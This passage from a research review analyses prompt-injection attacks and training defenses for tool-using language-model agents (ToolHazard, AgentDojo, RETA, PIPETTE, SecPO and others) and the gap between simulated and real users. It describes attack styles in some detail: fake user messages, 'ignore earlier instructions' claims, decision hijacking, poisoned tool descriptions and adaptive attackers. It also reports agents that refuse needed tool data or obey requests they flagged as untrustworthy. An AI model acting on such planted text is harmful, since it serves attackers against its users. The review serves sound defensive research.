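The figures for version 1.2.1 come from *SecOPD* (2026), a paper on another defense. The malicious text appears where outsiders could plausibly put it, such as in the body of an email. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), the benchmark also runs each attacker goal as an ordinary user request to see whether an agent could achieve it. As in ToolHazard, code checks the outcome. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as judge because an injection that fools the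 agent might fool the judge too.

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, found that some of AgentDojo's attacks make the user's task impossible by overwriting information it requires, such as the amounts on a bill. Some checks also fail an agent that did its task but sent an extra message. Fixing these problems raised the share of user tasks that GPT-4o completed under attack from 60.87% to 72.19%, so AgentDojo's completion rates are probably too low for the ToolHazard models as well. ToolHazard avoids the overwriting problem by adding its attacks after the original text.

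AgentDojo's standard attack is a message that poses as the user and asks the agent to do something else first. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that this attack succeeds only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no added defense, but a low success rate for a static attack like this one can be misleading.

### What the attacks in training contributed

Mou and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B (about 4 and 8 billion parameters), and left larger ones for later because of the computing power required. In the table, "completed" is the score on user tasks while the model is under attack, and "attacked" is the attack success rate with one attempt per case. ToolHazard's own test gives partial credit for partly completed tasks.

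| Model and training | ToolHazard test: completed | ToolHazard test: attacked | AgentDojo: completed | AgentDojo: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no added training | 38.19% | 25.05% | 30.03% | 14.23% |
| SFT | 67.29% | 29.88% | 37.93% | 14.65% |
| SFT+RL | 68.87% | 32.41% | 40.14% | 13.07% |
| ToolHazard training | 70.68% | 22.76% | 41.73% | 7.17% |
| Qwen3-8B, no added training | 67.64% | 36.10% | 43.05% | 29.16% |
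| SFT | 74.20% | 22.53% | 45.83% | 27.78% |
| SFT+RL | 73.93% | 19.27% | 46.53% | 27.08% |
| ToolHazard training | 75.94% | 18.06% | 52.08% | 18.34% |

Estimating how much of the improvement came from the attacks depends on what "SFT+RL" means. The main text does not define it, but an appendix describes a model with the same label as trained in clean (attack-free) environments. If the label means the same in both places, this model is the right comparison for ToolHazard training, because it went through both training stages without attacks.

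Training without attacks hardly changed the attack success rate on AgentDojo. Adding attacks to the training lowered it from 13.07% to 7.17% for the smaller model and from 27.08% to 18.34% for the larger one. Both models also completed more user tasks, so the drop did not come from refusing tasks. This is good evidence that training against attacks in generated environments can help in environments built by other people.

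In ToolHazard's own test, however, the larger model's attack success rate fell by 18 points in total, and training without attacks accounts for almost 17 of them. Adding attacks to the training lowered the rate by only another 1.21 points, which could easily be chance with 87 tasks and six attacks on each.

Clean training made the smaller model more vulnerable, raising its rate from 25.05% to 32.41%, and adding attacks to the training then lowered the rate to 22.76%. The rate probably rose after clean training because the model became more capable. Before training, it completed only 38% of its users' tasks, and Debenedetti and colleagues found that weak models often fail at the attacker's task even when they follow the injected instructions. The improvement from training with attacks is almost 10 points when measured against clean training, but only about 2 points when measured against the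 untrained model.

The larger model's resistance to attacks improved more on AgentDojo, the unfamiliar benchmark, than on ToolHazard's own test, which is odd. The type of attack may explain this. Mou and colleagues don't name the attack they used on AgentDojo, but if it was the standard one, it closely resembles one of the six in their training. AgentDojo would then have tested the models with new tools, tasks and attacker goals, but a familiar style of attack. ToolHazard's test mixes all six styles, and some may have been harder to learn to resist.

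### How many cases lie behind the percentages

The smaller model's AgentDojo result is more reliable than the larger one's. Its percentages all correspond to whole numbers of cases out of 949, the size of the full benchmark. Attacks succeeded in 135 cases before training, 124 after clean training and 68 after ToolHazard training. The fall from 124 to 68 is very unlikely to be due to chance, although repeating the training could give a somewhat different result.

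The larger model's percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of cases out of 949, but seven of the eight do out of 144, the size of the banking environment. Attacks succeeded in 42 cases before training and 39 after clean training. The paper does not say that this model was tested on banking alone, but the match is hard to explain otherwise. The exception, 18.34%, is the most important figure. It falls between 26 cases (18.06%) and 27 (18.75%), so it may be a misprint or come from a different set of cases.

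If about 26 of 144 is right, the drop from 39 is small enough that it could be due to chance. The larger model's higher starting rate might also come from the banking environment rather than its size. GPT-4o's results in 2024 varied widely between environments, and attacks in Slack succeeded 92% of the time.

Even the best result, a 7.17% attack success rate, is high for a single attempt. Someone who sent one such attack to each of ten randomly chosen users would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. The attacks are also static. The pipeline uses observations of an agent at work to decide where to plant the text, but unlike the adaptive attacks that broke most published defenses, it does not revise the text when the trained agent resists.

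### Styles of attack left out of training

Mou and colleagues also trained the larger model on three styles and tested it on the other three. The success rates below are for models without ToolHazard training.

| Style | How the planted text works | GPT-5 | Qwen3-8B | Role in this experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic combined | Claims the task is finished and tells the agent to ignore earlier instructions | 1.18% | 11.76% | Training |
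| Important message | Poses as the user and asks for something else first | 51.49% | 32.80% | Training |
| Reasoning criteria | Presents the attacker's request as an unmet condition of the task | 44.96% | 18.63% | Training |
| Multi-turn | Imitates a conversation in which the assistant has paused its task | 33.43% | 48.16% | Test |
| Decision hijacking | Claims the run will count as a failure unless the agent also meets the attacker's request | 44.82% | 53.30% | Test |
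| Tool selection | Poses as the user and supplies a ready-made tool call | 59.14% | 54.26% | Test |

On the three test styles, the attack success rate was 37.19% before training, 28.75% after clean training alone, and 26.92% after training on the other three styles. Mou and colleagues take the drop to 26.92% as a sign that the model learned to resist attacks in general and did not just memorize the training styles. However, the attacks in the training account for less than 2 of the 10 points, too little to tell from chance in a test of this size.

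The experiment doesn't show that resistance fails to carry over, either. Training on all six styles, including the three in the test, lowered the rate only to 25.45%, 3.3 points lower than with clean training, so there was little benefit to carry over.

The tool-selection attack was also not entirely new to the model, because it opens with the same fake message from the user as the important-message attack. The paper does not explain why the starting rate of 37.19% is well below the 48% to 54% it reports elsewhere for the same model and the same three styles. Researchers chose all six styles in advance, and Mou and colleagues left testing the trained models on attacks found in the wild to future work.

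### Where and when the agent meets the attack

Mou and colleagues varied where the attack appeared, using only the tool-selection style. It succeeded more often when the agent encountered it early in its task, and when it was in the last text field of a tool's response. Debenedetti and colleagues likewise found that injections near the end of a response worked best, succeeding up to 70% of the time against GPT-4o. Attacks also succeeded more often when tools returned free text instead of a structured format such as JSON, which labels each piece of data.

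The pipeline favors these effective places. It ranks fields by how early the agent reads them and, within one response, by how late they appear. It always adds the malicious text at the end of a field. These choices make the training attacks stronger but probably less varied in location. An agent could do well by distrusting the last part of whatever it reads, just as the CoinRun agents did well by running right. AgentDojo places injections at varied positions, so the smaller model's improvement there suggests that it learned more than to distrust the last part of a text.

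The attacker's request also hardly varies. The pipeline's instructions require it to be unrelated to the user's task and to leave the record that contains it unchanged. An agent trained this way may learn to ignore requests unrelated to its work. That rule is sensible, but it doesn't help when an attacker puts a false account number in an invoice that the user wants paid. AgentDojo covers part of this problem, because in 17% of its original test cases the tools needed for the user's task are also enough to carry out the attack. Mou and colleagues don't report results for these cases separately.

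### The number of environments

Despite the word "scaling" in the paper's title, neither the main text nor the appendices report a test of whether more environments make an agent more secure. All the ToolHazard models were trained on the same 60 environments, so it is unclear whether ten would have produced as good a result on AgentDojo.

Researchers could answer this with an experiment like the one with CoinRun, training separate models on, say, 5, 15, 30 and 60 environments, with the same total number of attacked tasks, and testing all of them on AgentDojo. Mou and colleagues put the cost of generation at about $0.59 per environment, $0.03 per task and $0.05 per attack, so all 191 environments and the 1,800 training attacks would cost a little over $200. Most of the expense would be in the repeated training.

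Song and colleagues did vary the number of environments, but they measured ordinary tool-use skill, not security. The smaller model's scores on two tool-use benchmarks rose fastest over the first 20 environments and more slowly after that. Training on the half of the environments most similar to one benchmark gave similar results to training on the least similar half. *ToolSpace* (2026) likewise reports that agents perform better with more environments and more diverse tasks.

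These results can't replace a security test, because clean training made the smaller model both more capable and easier to attack on ToolHazard's own benchmark.

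## Varying the attack: strategy, entry point and goal

ToolHazard varied tools, records, tasks and attack styles together, so its results can't show which mattered most. Other experiments from 2026 come closer to changing the attack's strategy, entry point or goal one at a time. The strategy is how the planted text gets the agent to act on it, for example by claiming that the user's task is already finished. The entry point is where the text reaches the agent, and the goal is what the attacker wants the agent to do.

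### When a trained attacker repeats itself

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven published defenses on the model Qwen3-4B, first with static attacks and then with adaptive ones. The most successful static attack on each defense succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the most successful adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time. Part of the rise may come from the choice of test cases. The static attacks ran on 420 cases, while the adaptive ones ran on 40 that the team had picked because the undefended model was vulnerable in them.

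An obvious remedy is to train a second model as the attacker and use its successful attacks as training data. The attacker writes several injections for each task and is rewarded when one works, which makes it more likely to write similar text. He and colleagues used an attacker of this kind, RL-Hammer, to extend a set of static attacks, then trained Qwen3-4B on the whole collection. RL-Hammer's attacks relied mostly on two templates. One family of attacks absent from the training data succeeded 30.7% of the time against the trained model, up from 25.7% against the original.

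The training helped in other ways. Across all five unseen families, the average attack success rate fell from 33.3% to 19.6%. The rate for a genetic search, an adaptive attack that keeps the most promising texts and alters them to make new ones, fell from 57.5% to 40.0%. But the protection was uneven, and the share of ordinary tasks the model completed also fell, from 61.9% to 49.5%.

Machine-learning researchers call this kind of repetition mode collapse. It is likely because an attack that works earns the same reward the hundredth time as the first. A defender trained on these attacks sees thousands of examples but few strategies, much as the CoinRun agents saw thousands of levels with the coin in the same place.

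### A reward for new strategies

RETA, the defense that He and colleagues propose, also rewards the attacker for using strategies it has not used before. Rewarding new wording would not be enough, since an attacker can rephrase a text and keep its strategy. RETA therefore compares descriptions of the strategies:

1. A language model reads each injection and describes how it presents the attacker's request.
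2. An embedding model turns the description into a list of numbers, x. A program then approximates x by combining a few "primitives", which are recurring elements of earlier strategies.
3. A judge model reads the descriptions of the primitives that contribute most and scores from 1 to 5 how fully they explain the injection.
4. The attacker earns a higher reward the less they explain.
5. Every 50 training steps, the program rebuilds its dictionary of primitives, adding successful injections that had scored only 1 or 2.

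To find the combination in step 2, the program minimizes

½‖x − Vz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the columns of V are the primitives and z holds their weights. The first term measures how badly the combination fits, and the second keeps most of the weights at zero. With a score of s from the judge, the reward for variety is

r = 1 − (s − 1)/4

An injection that the dictionary explains completely scores 5 and gets no reward, while one that scores 2 gets a reward of 0.75. Repeating a strategy earns little once it is in the dictionary, so the attacker has to keep finding new ones to collect this reward.

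The defender then trains on every attack that worked. It receives one reward for not carrying out the attacker's task, another for completing the user's task, and a smaller one for reasoning, before it acts, about whether its next tool calls follow from the user's request.

### How much the variety contributes

Only one of the team's experiments directly tests the reward for variety. They ran the attacker with and without the reward, divided each run into five phases, trained a new defender on the attacks from each phase, and tested each defender on an unseen family. The attack success rate rose from 20% in the first phase to 25% in the last without the reward, and fell from 50% to 20% with it. These trends support rewarding variety, but the final difference is only 5 percentage points, and the fall is steep partly because the run with the reward started at such a high rate.

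A second experiment separates the attacks from the reasoning step:

| Training of Qwen3-4B | Unseen static attacks | Genetic search | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static attacks only | 26.0% | 50.0% | 44.3% |
| Attacks from RETA's attacker | 4.19% | 17.5% | 55.7% |
| The same attacks, with reasoning and separate rewards | 2.90% | 7.5% | 60.8% |

Most of the improvement came from the new attacks, before the team added the reasoning step. However, this experiment compares generated attacks with hand-written ones, and the two sets differ in strength and number as well as variety. The 4.19% figure and the share of user tasks completed under static attack (51.2%) are also both identical to the paper's results for a differently trained model, so one pair may be a copying error.

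In the final test, six adaptive attacks succeeded an average of 2.92% of the time against RETA on Qwen3-4B and 3.75% on Llama-3.1-8B. Against Meta-SecAlign, the model trained on fixed templates, they succeeded 12.5% and 5.00% of the time. With 40 cases per attack, there were 7 successes against RETA and 30 against Meta-SecAlign on Qwen, which is a clear difference. On Llama there were 9 and 12, a difference that could be chance. The genetic search was the most successful attack against RETA, with 3 successes in 40 cases on Qwen. With so few cases, its true success rate could plausibly be between about 2% and 20%.

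RETA also had a drawback. Under adaptive attack, the Qwen model completed 55.8% of its users' tasks, compared with 69.2% for Meta-SecAlign. In some failures, it refused to use information from a tool that the user's task required. In others, it wrote in its reasoning that a request was untrustworthy and then carried it out anyway. The reward for security depended only on the outcome of the whole run, so training did not directly check that each action followed from the reasoning before it.

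### Whether a better attacker is a better teacher

The same team studied the question again in November, in *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They collected training attacks from RL-Hammer, from another trained attacker called PISmith, and from their own attacker, which earns a reward for variety only when its attack works. They trained defenders on each collection, by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or by reinforcement learning (RL). The last two columns show the success rate of the best of three unseen attacks on 40 AgentDojo cases. Two of these attacks were adaptive and made up to about 250 attempts per case.

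| Defender | Source of training attacks | Training tasks compromised | Attacks collected | Success rate after RL | Success rate after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | RL-Hammer | 33.39% | 4,282 | 27.5% | 15.0% |
| | PISmith | 68.75% | 7,132 | 47.5% | 12.5% |
| | PIPETTE | 70.54% | 8,299 | 20.0% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RL-Hammer | 25.18% | 1,671 | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| | PISmith | 27.32% | 1,783 | 27.5% | 20.0% |
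| | PIPETTE | 41.07% | 2,112 | 10.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith compromised more training tasks than RL-Hammer on both models, yet training on its attacks produced the weaker defense in three of the four comparisons. The differences were only one or two cases out of 40, except for Qwen after RL, where attacks succeeded in 19 cases instead of 11. These results give reason to doubt that a more successful attacker always supplies better training data, but they don't show that it usually supplies worse data.

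The evidence of mode collapse is stronger. Every 25 steps, He and colleagues built a dictionary from all successful attacks so far and had a language model judge, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well the dictionary explained an unseen family of attacks. On Qwen, RL-Hammer's score leveled off at about 0.20, PISmith's stopped improving after the first two measurements, and PIPETTE's later reached about 0.60.

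Both older attackers had incentives for variety, but these applied only to the surface of the text. RL-Hammer could earn its variety rewards by changing letter case or putting irrelevant text in front of a familiar attack. PISmith received a bonus for less predictable wording, but the bonus shrank once its attacks succeeded often.

PIPETTE's attacks gave the best defense in all four comparisons, but they were also the most numerous, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. PISmith's results suggest that quantity alone is not enough, but He and colleagues do not claim that low variety is the only cause of the weaker defenses. Nobody has checked the language model's scores against human judgments.

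Variety seems to help attackers as well as defenders. PIPETTE's attacker compromised more training tasks than either of the other two attackers, and an outsider could use the same reward to look for weaknesses.

A further test supports RETA's finding that the attacks matter more than the reasoning step. Training Qwen on PIPETTE's attacks with a simple reward cut the success rate of a family of static attacks not seen in training from 46.19% to 3.57%. Adding the reasoning step lowered it to 2.38%, and adding a reward for individual words and word fragments lowered it to 1.43%. Together, these additions improved usefulness more than security, raising the share of users' tasks the model completed under attack from 45.48% to 58.10%.

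RETA and PIPETTE both trained on AgentDyn, a benchmark of shopping, GitHub and everyday tasks, and tested mainly on AgentDojo. AgentDyn extends AgentDojo and shares its general tools for email, calendars, banking and files, so the test had new user tasks but many of the same tools. PIPETTE's attacker also trained only against the undefended model. In Go, attackers trained against each improved defender kept finding new ways to win, and He and colleagues leave such repeated rounds to future work.

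### The same text by another route

An agent that resists an instruction in an email may still obey the same instruction when it arrives another way. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in AgentDojo by placing the same attack either in a tool's results or in its description, which a model reads before deciding which tools to use. For Gemini-3-Flash, the attack succeeded 8.8% of the time in tool results and 74.6% in descriptions. For GPT-4.1, it succeeded 54.9% of the time in results and 6.8% in descriptions.

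When the attack moved from tool results to descriptions, 35 of the 78 pairs of models (44.9%) changed order. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about half of all pairs, so a model's rank against attacks in one place was almost no guide to its rank in the other.

For the typical model, testing tool results alone understated the worse rate by only 1.4 points (the median). The average was 9.1 points, mostly because of Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.4. Each model's riskier entry point was also fairly consistent. The one that was riskier across three of AgentDojo's environments was also riskier in the fourth 76.9% of the time, so a developer could use earlier tests to decide where to look first.

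The entry point also affected how well one defense worked. In a smaller test with three models in the banking environment, repeating the user's request lowered the success rate of attacks in tool results from 18.1% to 10.4%. It did not lower the rate for attacks in tool descriptions, which was 51.1% without the defense and 54.6% with it. A filter that withheld tools blocked every attack in both places, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agents completed from 64.6% to 27.1%. To use a tool description, an attacker has to get a malicious tool connected to the agent, which is usually harder than sending an email.

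Sakib and colleagues tested existing models without training any. *TRACER* (Mishra, Lahlou and Lukas, 2026) varied the entry point during training. A 3-billion-parameter model solved a school math problem, read misleading text, then answered again. The misleading text was a follow-up message, a retrieved document, a tool result or a message from another agent. An attack counted as a success if a correct answer became wrong.

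Attacks in follow-up messages succeeded 18% of the time against six versions of the model trained only on such attacks, but the same texts succeeded 53% of the time when they appeared in retrieved documents. Training directly on attacks in documents protected against them much better, lowering their success rate from 65.5% to 6.1%.

Training on both documents and tool results gave the best average across all four channels for a model of this size, 13.9%. Models trained on a single channel could be stronger on that channel but weaker on others. A model with 7 billion parameters averaged 9.4% after a single pass through the training data, with a much smaller trade-off between channels. Varying the entry point therefore broadened the protection for these models. But they took no actions and used no real tools, and the attacker only wanted a wrong answer to a math problem, so the results may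 not carry over to agents.

### Goals close to the user's task

Suppose a user asks an agent to book the best-reviewed hotel in a city. The agent can notice that a planted instruction to delete a calendar has nothing to do with hotels. But if the planted instruction is to book a different hotel, the agent calls the same tool whether or not it obeys, and only the hotel's name differs. ToolHazard's agents never practiced on this harder kind of attack.

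In *LOCALALIGN*, Gong, Wang and Liu (2026) argue that Meta-SecAlign has the same weakness. In one of its training examples, the user asks whether a forecast is sunny and permits only "true" or "false" as answers, while the planted instruction asks for a multiplication. The correct answer is "true", and the attacker wants "98". A model can learn to reject answers like "98" without learning to resist a planted instruction that leads to "false".

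LocalAlign generates these closer examples automatically. A language model reads the user's request, the accompanying text and the correct answer, then writes an instruction of the same general type that leads to a similar but wrong answer. Training teaches the defended model to prefer the correct answer, and gives more weight to examples in which the two answers compete closely. For each example, the margin is

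m = log π(correct answer) − log π(attacker's answer)

where π is the probability that the model gives an answer after reading the attacked text. The weight is

β = β₀ exp(λ tanh((μ − m)/σ))

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the margins in the current batch, and β₀ and λ are constants. A small margin produces a large weight, and the tanh function stops a few extreme examples from dominating.

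The direct evidence that close goals are harder to resist is modest. In 6,133 examples, Gong and colleagues found that a model defended by Meta-SecAlign was more likely to give the attacker's answer when the two answers were closer together. The correlation between distance and the probability of giving the attacker's answer was only −0.22, so distance accounts for about 5% of the variation in that probability.

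Their training experiment is more persuasive. The table shows the success rate of the best of five kinds of static attack against Llama-3.1-8B, on tests that were not part of the training:

| Test | Meta-SecAlign | LocalAlign without the close examples | LocalAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that draw on several documents (HotpotQA) | 44.0% | 24.0% | 8.0% |
| Questions about long documents (Qasper) | 45.0% | 27.0% | 7.0% |
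| Agents with tools (InjecAgent) | 13.5% | 21.5% | 0.0% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 8.2% | 14.1% | 0.0% |

Close examples helped in all four tests. Without them, LocalAlign did worse than Meta-SecAlign in two tests, even though it started from a model trained with Meta-SecAlign and used the same kind of data. The weighting may be harmful when the examples are poor, or results may vary a lot between training runs.

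LocalAlign protected less well against attacks that imitated the markers separating trusted from untrusted text. On HotpotQA, the attack success rate rose from 8% to 23%. With Qwen3-4B, these attacks succeeded 15.7% of the time on InjecAgent.

Chen and colleagues' tests of their training method, SecPO, provide a separate check on how much the attacker's goal matters. They used DTaP, a benchmark with 12 kinds of agent environment, and reported results separately for 481 cases in which the attacker's goal was close to the user's. The rates for the other 1,357 cases can be calculated from the reported totals. Each case has one fixed attack, and all three models are versions of Qwen3.6-27B.

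| Model | Goal close to the user's task | Other goals |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 58.8% | about 48% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 55.1% | about 43% |
| SecPO | 12.3% | about 6% |

Attacks with goals close to the user's request succeeded more often than other attacks against all three models, and about twice as often against SecPO. SecPO still resisted both kinds far better than Meta-SecAlign did, without special training on close goals. Chen and colleagues took each planted instruction from another training example chosen at random, so most had little to do with the user's request. Training on close goals may help, but it was not necessary for a large improvement.

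### Strong attacks without agent environments

SecPO is also strong evidence that an agent can become secure without varied environments. Its training used 19,157 examples, each with an instruction and some text, such as a request to write a program and the range of numbers it should cover. The attack went at the beginning or end of the text. The model had no tools to call and no sequence of steps to complete.

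Chen and colleagues made two changes to Meta-SecAlign's recipe. The first was to train on stronger attacks. For each example, an attacking model proposes eight versions of the planted instruction, the model in training responds to them, and a judge scores how far each response follows the attacker. The best version becomes the starting point for the next round. After 30 rounds, or 240 attempts, the strongest attack becomes training data. The search always targets the latest version of the model, so attacks that have stopped working are replaced by ones that still work.

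The other change was to the training objective. Meta-SecAlign rewards the model for preferring the correct answer, but also penalizes it for moving too far from the original model's behavior on the attacked text. This is meant to preserve its general abilities, but the original model often obeys the attack, so the penalty works against the defense. SecPO instead uses the original model's behavior on the same text without the attack. The ideal is

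π(answer | attacked text) = π₀(answer | clean text)

where π₀ is the original model. A model that met this condition would respond as if the attack were not there. The developer can calculate the right-hand side during training, because the developer added the attack and still has the clean text.

Chen and colleagues measured the effect of each change on SEP, a benchmark of single instructions with accompanying text. The table shows how often a genetic search succeeded within 800 attempts:

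| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks, old objective (Meta-SecAlign) | 89.1% | 93.7% |
| Strong attacks, old objective | 29.2% | 60.9% |
| Strong attacks, new objective (SecPO) | 12.3% | 13.3% |

For the larger model, the team reused the attacks they had found against the smaller one. Reusing them saved a lot of computing, but it may be why stronger attacks alone helped the larger model less. The comparison doesn't include a model trained with the new objective and fixed attacks, so it can't show how well the objective works on its own.

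SecPO also protected agents. Its overall attack success rate was 8.8% on AgentDojo and 7.6% on DTaP, where the rate was 45.9% for Meta-SecAlign and 50.8% with no defense. None of AgentDyn's 560 static attacks worked. The model completed as many ordinary AgentDyn tasks as before (71.7%), including tasks that required it to change its plan after reading a tool's result. The AgentDojo tests also repeated the user's request to the agent as a reminder, but the undefended model got the same reminder and still failed in 81.3% of the adaptive cases.

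SecPO even resisted planted instructions written on images, an entry point absent from its training. Chen and colleagues allowed up to 1,600 attempts to find an instruction that worked, but none succeeded for any of the three attacker goals. The success rates against Meta-SecAlign were 77% to 100%.

An experiment with SecOPD, a different training method for defense, gives the clearest measure of how much the strength of training attacks affects agents' security. Chen and colleagues replaced only the attacks in its training data with their own stronger ones, and the attack success rate on DTaP fell from 48.4% to 15.5%. Neither version used agent environments for training, so none of this improvement came from varying them.

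### Can strength replace variety?

In these experiments, training against strong attacks on ordinary text protected the model well in agent environments it had never trained in. But SecPO's training data was varied in other ways. Its thousands of examples covered many tasks and attacker goals, and the search could change strategy for each one. RL-Hammer and PISmith trained against a fixed model, so an attack that worked once could keep earning rewards. SecPO's search ran against a model that was learning to resist. This probably forced some variety in strategy without a separate reward for it, although Chen and colleagues did not measure how varied the attacks were.

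SecPO also depends on labels. The developer's software puts all untrusted text into a special type of message, whether it comes from an email, a web page or an image. The model therefore doesn't have to learn where untrusted text tends to appear, something varied environments might otherwise teach it. The labels may explain much of SecPO's success with new entry points. They would help little if the software treated a malicious tool description as trusted.

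The larger model was also already a capable agent, completing 89.7% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks before any security training. The smaller ToolHazard model completed about 30% of its tasks under attack before training. Weak models may still need practice in many environments to become useful, even if they can learn to resist attacks from simpler examples.

No experiment has yet trained the same model on equally strong attacks with and without varied agent environments. The closest comparison is between PIPETTE and SecPO, which both used Qwen3.6-27B. A genetic search succeeded against PIPETTE in 2 of 40 AgentDojo cases and against SecPO in 7 of 80. However, PIPETTE faced a small attacking model that had up to 248 attempts, while SecPO faced a much stronger one that had up to 800. The cases also differed, so we can't tell from these results which kind of training works better.

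The attacks that still succeed against SecPO suggest where agent environments might matter more. In 75 of its 140 failures on DTaP, the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's. Often the planted text presented an unauthorized action as a necessary step in the user's work. Chen and colleagues expect that future attackers may supply false information instead of instructions, such as a bug report that leads a coding agent to install a malicious package. Learning to ignore planted instructions wouldn't protect a model from such a report, because it contains none. The model would have to check whether the report is true, and it can't practice that in SecPO's training, which uses single responses.

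## Measuring how far simulated users and tools differ from real ones

An agent has to run commands and ask people questions to find out whether a bug report is true. It can practice this in simulation only if the simulated tools and users respond roughly as real ones would. The equivalent of system identification for a language-model agent is to record what happens in deployment and fit the generator to the recordings.

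*Physical AI* describes system identification as Bayesian inference, which carries over directly:

p(ξ | D) ∝ p(D | ξ) p(ξ)

For an email agent, D would be logs from real inboxes. The generator's settings, ξ, might include the share of each type of message, how often a tool times out, and how much detail users give in their first request. p(ξ) represents what the developer already knew about these settings, for instance from a tool's documentation. p(D | ξ) is the probability that a generator with those settings would produce the logs. The data also have to be informative, because logs from a month in which nobody used the calendar can't show how the calendar tool fails.

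A developer can also replay real data instead of building a generator. OpenAI takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes the old model's reply, has a new model write another, and counts the undesired replies to forecast how the new model will behave after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) applies this method to about 1.3 million conversations. According to an online summary, for kinds of misbehavior whose rate changed by at least half, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 got the direction of change right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for deliberately difficult prompts. Agents with tools are the hardest case because a recording can't show how a file system would have responded to a command the old model never ran, so testing them still requires a simulator.

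### Simulated customers and real people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured how closely models imitate users. They used τ-bench, which tests an agent on airline and retail customer service, normally with a language model playing the customer. They recruited 451 people online to play the customer instead, covering each of 165 tasks three times, and then had 31 models play the customer in the same tasks. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

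For each behavior, they compared the simulator's rate M with the human rate H:

similarity = 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o used a polite phrase in 49.0% of its turns and people used one in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a similarity of 48. Turns of three words or fewer made up 1.0% of GPT-4o's turns and 29.0% of people's, which gives a similarity of 7. The team averaged such scores within four areas of behavior, then added one score for how often the agent succeeded and one for how the customer rated it. The "people" column shows how well separate groups of people matched one another.

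| Measure | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 (best overall) | Best simulator on this measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style, such as politeness and length | 87.4 | 45.1 | 60.8 |
| How much information customers give, and how early | 97.9 | 86.6 | 88.9 |
| Hedging and questions | 88.0 | 74.5 | 83.1 |
| Frustration, accusations and changes of plan | 93.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 |
| Agent's success on easy and hard tasks | 91.9 | 88.1 | 91.9 |
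| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 | 78.3 |
| Average | 92.7 | 76.0 | 76.0 |

Simulated customers were easier to serve. One person returning an air purifier typed little more than a name and a ZIP code and took eight turns to finish, while GPT-4o, playing the customer, wrote full sentences and finished in three. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators, and its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models than with people.

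Stronger models were not reliably better at playing customers. Scores rose within the GPT series, from 62.1 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 73.5 for GPT-5.1, but Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 and the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro only 61.7. Zhou and colleagues also tried to make GPT-5-mini more realistic on 50 tasks by prompting it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and get annoyed at errors. It became less polite, as intended, but it also hedged about twice as often as people, and its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

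Developers who compare only the agent's success rates can overestimate how realistic a simulated user is. When playing the user, Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched people's task outcomes as closely as groups of people matched one another, but its overall score was 60.3.

The participants were playing a role, lived in the United States and mostly spoke English as their first language. The team also counted behaviors by matching words, so some of the "frustration" may have been unrelated to the agent's errors. Nobody attacked the agent, so the consequences for security are conjecture. An agent trained with simulated customers who say everything at the start might learn to distrust any later instruction, and then refuse real customers who remember something halfway through.

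A simulator's ranking also depends on the task and the measure. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) had a model describe how each user behaved in thousands of real and simulated conversations, sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters, and compared how often each cluster occurred. HumanLM-opinion, a model trained to imitate people, was among the three simulators closest to real users on coding, out of 24, but came last of the 31 in the customer-service study.

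### Whether a fitted simulator trains a better assistant

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing system identification for language models. They made two user simulators from the same model. They fine-tuned one on the users' side of real conversations from WildChat, a public collection, and only instructed the other to play a user. They trained a copy of the same small assistant with each simulator, and 283 people compared the resulting assistants on writing tasks.

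People preferred the assistant trained with the fitted simulator to the original assistant 58.1% of the time, but preferred the one trained with the role-playing simulator to the original only 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. Using a bigger model improved the fitted simulator but made no clear difference to a role-playing one.

This difference didn't show up when the role-playing simulator played the user, as the two assistants scored 88.5 and 88.7 out of 100. When the fitted simulator played the user, the assistant trained with role-playing scored 72.9 and the other scored 82.5. OpenAI's robot-hand policies had also looked equal in simulation.

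This is good evidence that fitting helps, though it concerns conversation quality, not security. The benefit may also be limited to the kind of use the data came from. UserLM-8B, another simulator fine-tuned on WildChat, scored only 62.0 as a customer in τ-bench. Suh and colleagues add that a simulator has to stay realistic as training changes the assistant, since people may respond differently to the changed assistant.

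### Language models in place of tools

Some developers also have a language model simulate the tools, so they don't have to write software for each environment. *EnvSimBench*, by Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), tests how accurately models do this. Its 400 samples come from 167 of the synthetic environments built for *EnvScaler*, whose environments ToolHazard apparently shares. Each of seven models received a system's current records, a tool call and the tool's code, and had to predict the tool's reply and the changes to the records. The team ran the code to get the correct answers.

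| Changes the call makes to the records | Predictions with every record right, lowest to highest of seven models |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99–100% |
| 1 | 36–72% |
| 2 | 8–28% |
| 3 | 24–36% |
| 4 | 6–30% |
| 5 | 0–4% |
| 6 | 0–8% |
| 7 to 12 | 4–28% |

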